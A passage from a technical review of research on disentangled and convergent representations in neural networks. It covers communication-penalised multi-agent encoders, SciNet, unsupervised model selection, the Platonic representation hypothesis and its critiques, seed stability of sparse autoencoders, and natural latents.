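Each agent has its own decoder and its own filter, which determines which latents reach it. The total loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

- the prediction loss, Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ*)², where aᵢ is decoder i's answer and aᵢ* is the correct one;
- the number of latents that the encoder uses at all;
- the communication loss, Σᵢ nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of latents that pass through filter i.

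Gradient descent can't directly minimize a whole-number count, so the method replaces the counts with noise. Each filter adds random noise to each latent, and the more noise it adds, the less information about that latent gets through. Training adjusts the noise's standard deviation σ for each filter and latent, but σ doesn't change from input to input. The communication loss becomes the sum of −log σ over all filters and latents, with σ measured relative to the latent's own spread.

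Suppose mass m and charge q are independent with variance 1, and one agent must estimate m and the other q, each with an error variance of 0.01. With the code (m, q), each agent needs one latent at σ = 0.1, which adds a penalty of −log 0.1 = 2.3. The other latent can have σ = 1, which adds no penalty, so the total for both agents is 4.6. With the sum and difference, rescaled to variance 1, each agent needs both latents at σ = 0.1, and the total is 9.2. If a single agent needed both mass and charge to this accuracy, the total would be 4.6 with either code.

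The filter resembles a VAE's diagonal posterior because it adds independent noise to each latent and its penalty contains the same −log σ term as the VAE's KL divergence. If the answers depend more strongly on one quantity than on another, this noise can favour particular axes even with a single decoder. Training one decoder on all the questions with the same penalty would show how much dividing the questions among several decoders adds.

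The weights of the three losses also need tuning. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues suggest choosing the run that separates the most latents while still predicting well. This doesn't require knowing the true factors, but it favours runs that look disentangled.

### Two charged particles

The main example uses simulated data on two particles with masses m₁ and m₂ and charges q₁ and q₂. The encoder receives two series of ten positions for each particle. One shows the particle after a standard collision, and the other shows it moving near a fixed reference charge.

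Each of four decoders then gets a projectile's speed and has to predict the angle that makes the projectile knock a particle into a hole. Decoders 1 and 2 send particles 1 and 2 through the air, with no electric force. Decoder 3 rolls particle 1 across a table while particle 2, fixed in place, attracts or repels it. Decoder 4 does the same with the roles reversed.

With three latents available, the network learned this division:

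| Latent | What it stored | Decoders that received it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₁ | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | m₂ | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | approximately q₁ · q₂ | 3 and 4 |

The third latent contains only the product of the charges because the force between the particles depends on that product, and no question requires either charge alone. The overlap between decoders 3 and 4 also helps keep m₁ out of this latent. Without decoder 4, the third latent could include some of m₁ without requiring any additional latents, since decoder 3 receives m₁ anyway. Decoder 4 doesn't need m₁ and would have to receive another latent to remove it.

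Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues also tried two encoders, which separated the charges q₁ and q₂. If one encoder observes only particle 1 and the other only particle 2, neither can calculate the product q₁q₂, so each has to send its own particle's charge. Dividing the observations therefore separates factors that the questions alone would leave combined.

### Two qubits

The second example is a pair of qubits, the basic units of quantum information. A full description takes 15 numbers, three for each qubit alone and nine for the correlations between them. The encoder received the probabilities of 75 fixed, randomly chosen measurements. One decoder had to predict measurements on the first qubit, another had to predict measurements on the second, and a third had to predict joint measurements on both.

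The network used 15 of the 75 available latents. The first two decoders each received three latents, with none in common, and the third received all 15. The preprint version started with 20 latents and also used 15.

The three latents for each qubit contained combinations of its coordinates x, y and z. Every decoder that needed one of these coordinates needed all three, so separating them would not have reduced communication.

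The nine remaining latents could also include information about the single qubits without penalty, because the only decoder that receives them also receives all the other latents. The definition therefore ensures only that the single-qubit latents exclude correlations. The published plots show only the six single-qubit latents.

### Different questions, different factors

The journal version gives the sum of initial position x₀ and velocity v as an example of a poor choice of latent, because x₀ and v are useful separately but their sum is generally not useful for prediction.

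But this depends on the questions the agents have to answer. If a particle moves at constant velocity, x₀ + v is its position one second later, and x₀ − v is its position one second earlier. If one agent has to predict the first and another the second, the sum and difference are the efficient code. The observer then sends two latents instead of the four it would need with x₀ and v.

The method therefore recovers the quantities that a particular set of experiments needs separately. Position and velocity are more plausibly natural factors if many different experiments need them separately, but someone still has to choose the experiments.

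### SciNet and the independence assumption

SciNet, an earlier system by several of the same researchers, relied on statistical independence (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018, *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*). It has one encoder and one decoder, and the decoder also receives a question. It uses the β-VAE loss, except that the decoder has to answer the question instead of reconstructing the input.

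In one test, the encoder received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum, and the decoder had to predict the pendulum's position at a given time. The spring constant and the damping varied between examples. SciNet stored each in its own latent and left a third unused. Its typical error was below 2% of the pendulum's initial amplitude.

Iten and colleagues attribute the separation to the pressure towards independent latents. However, the encoder also had a diagonal posterior, which is a more likely cause given the earlier evidence on β-VAEs. They acknowledge that the textbook variables appeared "under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling" and that separating correlated parameters would need additional criteria.

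The communication penalty can favor separate latents even for factors that are correlated in the data. If heavier particles in the dataset tended to have larger charges, a code with independent latents could not give mass and charge each their own latent. But for an agent that needs only the mass, the communication penalty would still be lowest if the mass had its own latent.

Another SciNet experiment shows why a simple description can still have arbitrary axes. The network received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them at later times. Each of its two latents could change only by a fixed amount per time step. The latents learned weighted sums of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. On the simulated circular orbits, both angles change at a constant rate, and so does any weighted sum of them. The restriction therefore favoured a Sun-centred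 description but not a separate latent for each planet.

Giving agents different questions could help separate the factors. For example, an agent that has to predict only the Sun's position needs only Earth's angle, because the Sun's direction from Earth is always opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) later extended SciNet to learn a system's variables and equations at the same time, also from simulated data.

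### Many tasks, one network

Poulsen Nautrup's "agents" need not be separate learners. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) argues that continuous communication turns several agents into a "single large network", while a discrete channel keeps them separate. By that standard, the observer and the decoders form one network with several outputs, each with access to only a few latents.

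Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that a network of this kind can recover the true factors. Each task in their theorem depends on only a few factors, through a linear predictor. Training works on two levels:

1. For each task, fit a linear predictor that uses no more latents than the task has relevant factors.
2. Choose the shared encoder that makes these restricted predictors as accurate as possible on average.

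With infinitely many tasks and some further conditions, the best encoder gives every factor its own latent, up to order and scale. This holds even if the factors are dependent and the input can't be reconstructed from them. A variant of the theorem limits only the average number of latents per task, a constraint that closely resembles the communication loss.

The tasks have to vary enough to separate the factors. If a noticeable share of them used mass and charge only through m + q, those tasks would need one latent instead of two if m + q had its own latent. The theorem excludes this by requiring the weights to vary enough that such a coincidence has zero probability. Two factors that always appear in the same tasks would also stay mixed, like the coordinates of a qubit.

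Lachapelle and colleagues report that a practical version disentangled the factors in tasks built from 3D Shapes. In a simulation, they also found that disentangled codes gave better predictions than linearly mixed ones when only 5% of the factors mattered, examples were few, and the predictor had a penalty on absolute weights. With many examples, all the methods performed similarly.

Training on many tasks can also produce an abstract code in the geometric sense, without any limit on the number of latents. Suppose each task is to judge which side of a line a noisy point lies on. The right level of confidence depends on the point's distance from the line, and the distances from two non-parallel lines determine the point's position.

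*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) tested this idea with recurrent networks, which process their inputs step by step. The researchers trained a decoder to read the underlying variables from a network's hidden layer in three quadrants of the latent space, then tested it in the fourth. The median r² over five networks was 0.96 in the new quadrant and 0.97 in the three used for training. This gap shrank as the number of tasks grew. The result also held for correlated inputs and curved boundaries, but it requires tasks that together cover every direction of the latent space.

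As with any code that is abstract in this sense, single units need not represent single variables. Aligning the variables with individual latents requires something more, such as a limit on how many latents each task may use. Johnston and Fusi had earlier reported that abstract codes emerge in networks trained on multiple tasks, and *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies how such codes develop during training.

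### Discrete messages

People describe new things by recombining familiar words, so researchers have asked whether networks that communicate in discrete symbols also learn to represent factors separately. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022) compared such networks with β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs on dSprites and the real photographs of MPI3D. A speaker (the encoder) described an image in up to ten symbols, usually from a vocabulary of 256, and a listener (the decoder) rebuilt the image from the message.

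Each model was trained on 10% of the images and then frozen. Linear readouts were trained on a small number of labelled examples and tested on combinations of factors missing from the training set. On dSprites with 100 or 500 labels, the features that the listener computed from the message gave better results than any layer of the β-VAE or β-TCVAE. The two VAEs generally did best with no penalty (β = 0). Raising β tended to improve their disentanglement scores but made them worse at handling new combinations.

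This does not show that the messages were more compositional. Linear readouts worked poorly on the symbols themselves, and the advantage appeared only after the listener had processed them. Xu and colleagues also used different scores for the two kinds of code. They scored the messages by topographic similarity, which measures whether similar inputs get similar messages. This score was only weakly related to success on new combinations.

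The seven factors of MPI3D have 100 values in total, so a message of seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 could name each factor's value in a fixed order. The models did not learn such a code, and they generally did better with longer messages or larger vocabularies. The test combinations were selected at random, which makes for an easier test than leaving every square on the right out of training, for example.

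A stricter measure of compositionality may predict generalisation better. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) borrows from disentanglement research and checks whether each position in a message refers to one attribute, such as colour first and shape second. Languages with this property were very likely to generalise, but languages that merely had high topographic similarity were not.

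### Mismatched agents

Agents may also differ in how they process images. In *Disentangling Categorization in Multi-agent Emergent Communication*, Garcia, Clouse and Butler (2022) paired senders and receivers that each used one of three kinds of image network: an ordinary one, one that compares parts of an image with stored examples (ProtoPNet), and one that aligns some latents with known categories (concept whitening). The pairs played a referential game with messages made of discrete symbols.

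Pairs with the same kind of network usually communicated better. Garcia and colleagues report that a mismatch could reduce accuracy by up to 40%, but conclude that it can also make the language more compositional. The table shows their topographic similarity scores for photographs of ten bird species and for mini-ImageNet, where the test images came from categories missing from training.

| Sender | Birds: matching receiver | Birds: other receivers | mini-ImageNet: matching receiver | mini-ImageNet: other receivers |
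|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.36 | 0.36, 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.32, 0.18 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.35 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.36, 0.45 |
| Concept whitening | 0.24 | 0.41, 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.34, 0.26 |

The highest score on each dataset came from a mismatched pair, but only five of the twelve mismatched pairs scored higher than the matching pair with the same kind of sender. One of those five was ahead by only 0.003, and many of the error ranges overlap. On average, mismatched pairs scored slightly lower than matching pairs on both datasets. The two highest-scoring pairs communicated poorly, with accuracies of about 49% on birds and 33% on mini-ImageNet.

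These agents differed in how they represented images, but every receiver had the same task and received the whole message. Unlike the decoders in the charged-particle experiment, none could reduce communication by receiving one factor without the others.

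## Agreement between separately trained models as evidence of objectivity

Agreement can also serve as a test after training. Researchers train several networks separately, with no loss term that rewards agreement, and then compare their codes. If the codes match, the networks may have found something real, or they may share the same biases.

### Choosing models by their agreement

Locatello and colleagues found no quantity, such as reconstruction error, that identified the disentangled training runs without labels. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, propose using agreement between runs instead. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

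1. Train models with several settings, and with many random seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure how similar every latent of one model is to every latent of the other, ignoring signs. Leave out inactive latents, whose KL divergence from the prior is 0.01 or less. Then score how close each remaining latent comes to having exactly one match.
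4. Give each model the median score over its comparisons.

In step 3, each latent contributes r²/Σ, where r is its highest similarity with any latent of the other model and Σ is the sum of its similarities with all of them. A latent that matches one latent perfectly and has zero similarity with the rest contributes 1, whatever the order or sign of the latents. If two models each have two latents and one code is the other rotated by 45°, every similarity is 0.71, so each latent contributes 0.5/1.41 = 0.35.

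But if both models had mixed the factors in the same way, they would score 1. UDR therefore assumes that disentangled codes resemble one another and that entangled codes differ from one another. Duan and colleagues base the first assumption on Rolínek's analysis, in which the diagonal posterior determines the axes up to order and sign. The second assumption rests mainly on experiments in which separately trained networks learned different codes.

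Duan and colleagues tested UDR on models from Locatello's large comparison. Its rankings correlated on average at 0.54 with those of four scores that need labels, or at 0.60 when the comparisons also included models with different settings. The four scores correlated on average at 0.67 with one another, so UDR agreed with them almost as well as they agreed among themselves. Five comparisons per model were enough for a reasonable ranking.

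UDR cannot find a single good model among bad ones, because no other model resembles the good one. It also tends to give higher scores to models that leave out factors. If every run cleanly encoded only position, every run would get a perfect score.

A high score also does not show that the latents are the true causes. In the lamp and paint example, β-VAEs would tend to learn the brightness of the object and of the wall in run after run, and UDR would give them high scores. Duan and colleagues consider this an advantage because UDR does not lower a model's score for describing colour by hue and saturation when the labels use red, green and blue. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, UDR tests statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability.

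### What else could make models agree

Agreement between two networks is evidence that a feature is real only to the extent that they would be less likely to agree if it were not. Suppose they would agree with probability 0.9 if the feature were real and 0.8 if it came from their shared architecture. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, agreement changes the odds only to 9 to 8 in favor of a real feature. If the architectures differed enough to lower the second probability to 0.1, the odds would become 9 to 1.

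Different comparisons test different explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle which inputs belong together | chance similarity |
| Compare untrained networks | shared architecture |
| Train on different datasets | peculiarities of one dataset |
| Train with different losses or procedures | shared training bias |
| Use different kinds of data, such as images and text | flaws of one kind of sensor |

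Even image models and text models are trained on data with a common cause, since people choose what to photograph and what to write about. A code that both kinds of model share may therefore reflect human interests.

Similar performance is weaker evidence of objectivity than similar codes. Sevetlidis compared classifiers with similar accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, and found that different training constraints could produce different internal representations.

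Untrained networks can score higher on agreement than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes the inner products between the codes of all pairs of inputs within each network, centres them, and measures how well the two networks' results match. It equals 1 if the codes differ only by a rotation, reflection, shift or overall scaling. Trained models scored 0.612, compared with 0.864 for models with random weights.

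The paper attributes a substantial part of the agreement to shared architecture. We can't simply subtract the untrained networks' score from the trained networks' score, because two untrained networks may agree by passing on similarities already in the text, which training then changes. But the comparison does show that a CKA of 0.6 is not, on its own, evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

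### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows.

Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. If three of those images are paired with three of those captions, the overlap is 0.3. Chance would give about 0.01.

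Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar codes. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. But the overlap between vision and language reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer codes work well for many tasks than work well for only a few. Larger networks are better at finding the best code, if there is one, and may also be more strongly biased toward simple solutions.

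They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world of separate events. Every kind of sensor records each event without losing information. A contrastive learner has to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. Its best code f satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If thunder and lightning occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is 3.0. This number is the same whether the learner sees pictures or words, so learners of both kinds end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant.

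Inner products do not determine the axes, so even in this ideal world the learners agree only on the overall arrangement of the code.

Real sensors also lose information. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words cannot fully convey, and a belief in freedom of speech, which is hard to convey in an image. They found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language models. They acknowledge that AI researchers may be steering models towards human-like representations, which would cause convergence even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

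*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the models' convergence. It suggests more modestly that the models may converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

### Chance, neighbours and distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. For a fixed number of inputs, the CKA between unrelated codes rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

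To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. They then set scores below a threshold, typically the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, to zero and rescaled the rest so that perfect agreement stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.17.

The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model performance from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

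Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

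Enlarging the collection to 15 million images reduced the overlap between vision and language models among ten neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models was stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

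Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not continue the earlier upward trend when the researchers used reasoning and knowledge tests to measure performance. The trend partly continued when they used some older language tests instead.

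In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects every input. The trees of vision and language models generally shared more links as the models became more capable. When the comparison also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

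Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree is not a purely global measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. Agreement between the trees therefore mostly repeats the result for single nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the CKA trend disappears after correction for chance. The CKA expected by chance depends on how many directions a layer's code effectively uses, so correcting the best score over all layers can penalise larger models too heavily. For one family of language models, this correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they instead compared layers at a fixed depth, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

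### What more data cannot settle

Two runs can also differ because the loss has many equally good solutions. Shi and colleagues study this in a linear autoencoder, x̂ = WEx, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. During training, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW stays constant, so the final code depends on the starting weights.

With one input and one latent, E and W are single numbers e and w, and e² − w² stays constant during training. Perfect reconstruction requires ew = 1. A run that starts at e = w = 0.1 ends at e = w = 1. A run that starts at e = 2 and w = 0.1 ends at about e = 2.06 and w = 0.49, so its codes are about twice as large as the first run's. With several latents, different starting weights can stretch some directions more than others, which changes the distances between codes.

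More training data does not remove this difference, but weight decay does, because it lets the code vary only by rotation or reflection, as in Kunin and colleagues' result. Two networks may therefore agree on distances because both were trained to keep their weights small, even though the data would allow other distances.

Different objectives can also have the opposite effect, hiding structure that the models share. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that two contrastive learners with different losses can agree on which distances are larger but disagree on their sizes. A measure that compares the sizes would miss this shared ordering. In experiments, the main predictions held for these simplified models, but several failed for trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

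### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct test, because researchers can train several on the same activations of one language model and change only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using autoencoders with 131,000 latents and activations from Meta's Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

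The version that keeps only the k largest latents depended more on the seed than the version that penalizes their absolute values, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

Earlier results were mixed. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average similarity of 0.376 between autoencoders trained on a small language model with two different seeds, where identical autoencoders would score 1. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary sparse autoencoders found similar features with different seeds, but those trained only to preserve the language model's output did not. This suggests that many sets of features can produce the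 same output. These studies used different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 30%.

The features that fail to reappear may matter less than you would expect from their number. Kurochkin (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

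As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run. Different runs may therefore describe the same subspace with rotated axes. Similarly, Nelson's pairs of separately trained networks were more alike in the arrangement of their codes than in their individual axes.

Kurochkin also built more stable autoencoders by pooling the distinct features from several seeds, without reducing explained variance. Pooling makes the features easier to reproduce but not more correct, because a stable choice of axes may be only a convention when the data don't determine the axes.

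### Natural latents

Another approach is to ask when two learners' variables must be translatable, whatever their architectures. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem about this for two learners that predict the same distribution of observations but may explain it with different latent variables.

Divide each observation into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* for this division if it meets two conditions:

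- mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent;
- redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

In the earlier example with three independent coins, one part is (A, B) and the other is (A, C). A is a natural latent because each part determines it and the parts have nothing else in common. Another learner might use (A, B) as its latent. This satisfies mediation but is not redundant, since the second part does not determine B. We can still read A from it.

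Any redundant latent R is a function of any latent Λ that satisfies mediation. Suppose R could still vary once we knew Λ. Each part determines R, so the parts would vary together even given Λ, which contradicts mediation. So if each learner has a natural latent, each latent determines the other, and the learners can translate in both directions.

The conditions do not have to hold exactly. The same reasoning gives

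H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|Λ) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

The first term on the right measures how far mediation fails, and the other two measure how far redundancy fails. If the three terms are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05 bits, at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R remain once we know Λ.

A natural latent does not always exist. The coin products A·B and A·C have none, because only a constant is exactly redundant and a constant does not explain their correlation. The theorem also does not determine a unique set of axes, since any rotation of a natural latent is also a natural latent. It does not distinguish facts about the scene from flaws that both parts share, such as the yellow tint in the two-camera example.

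The result is mathematical, and the comparisons of vision models, language models and sparse autoencoders did not measure its two conditions. Researchers could test them directly by dividing images into halves and checking whether each half predicts a latent and whether the halves are independent once that latent is known. Testing independence would be difficult because neighbouring parts of an image also share edges, textures and other local detail.
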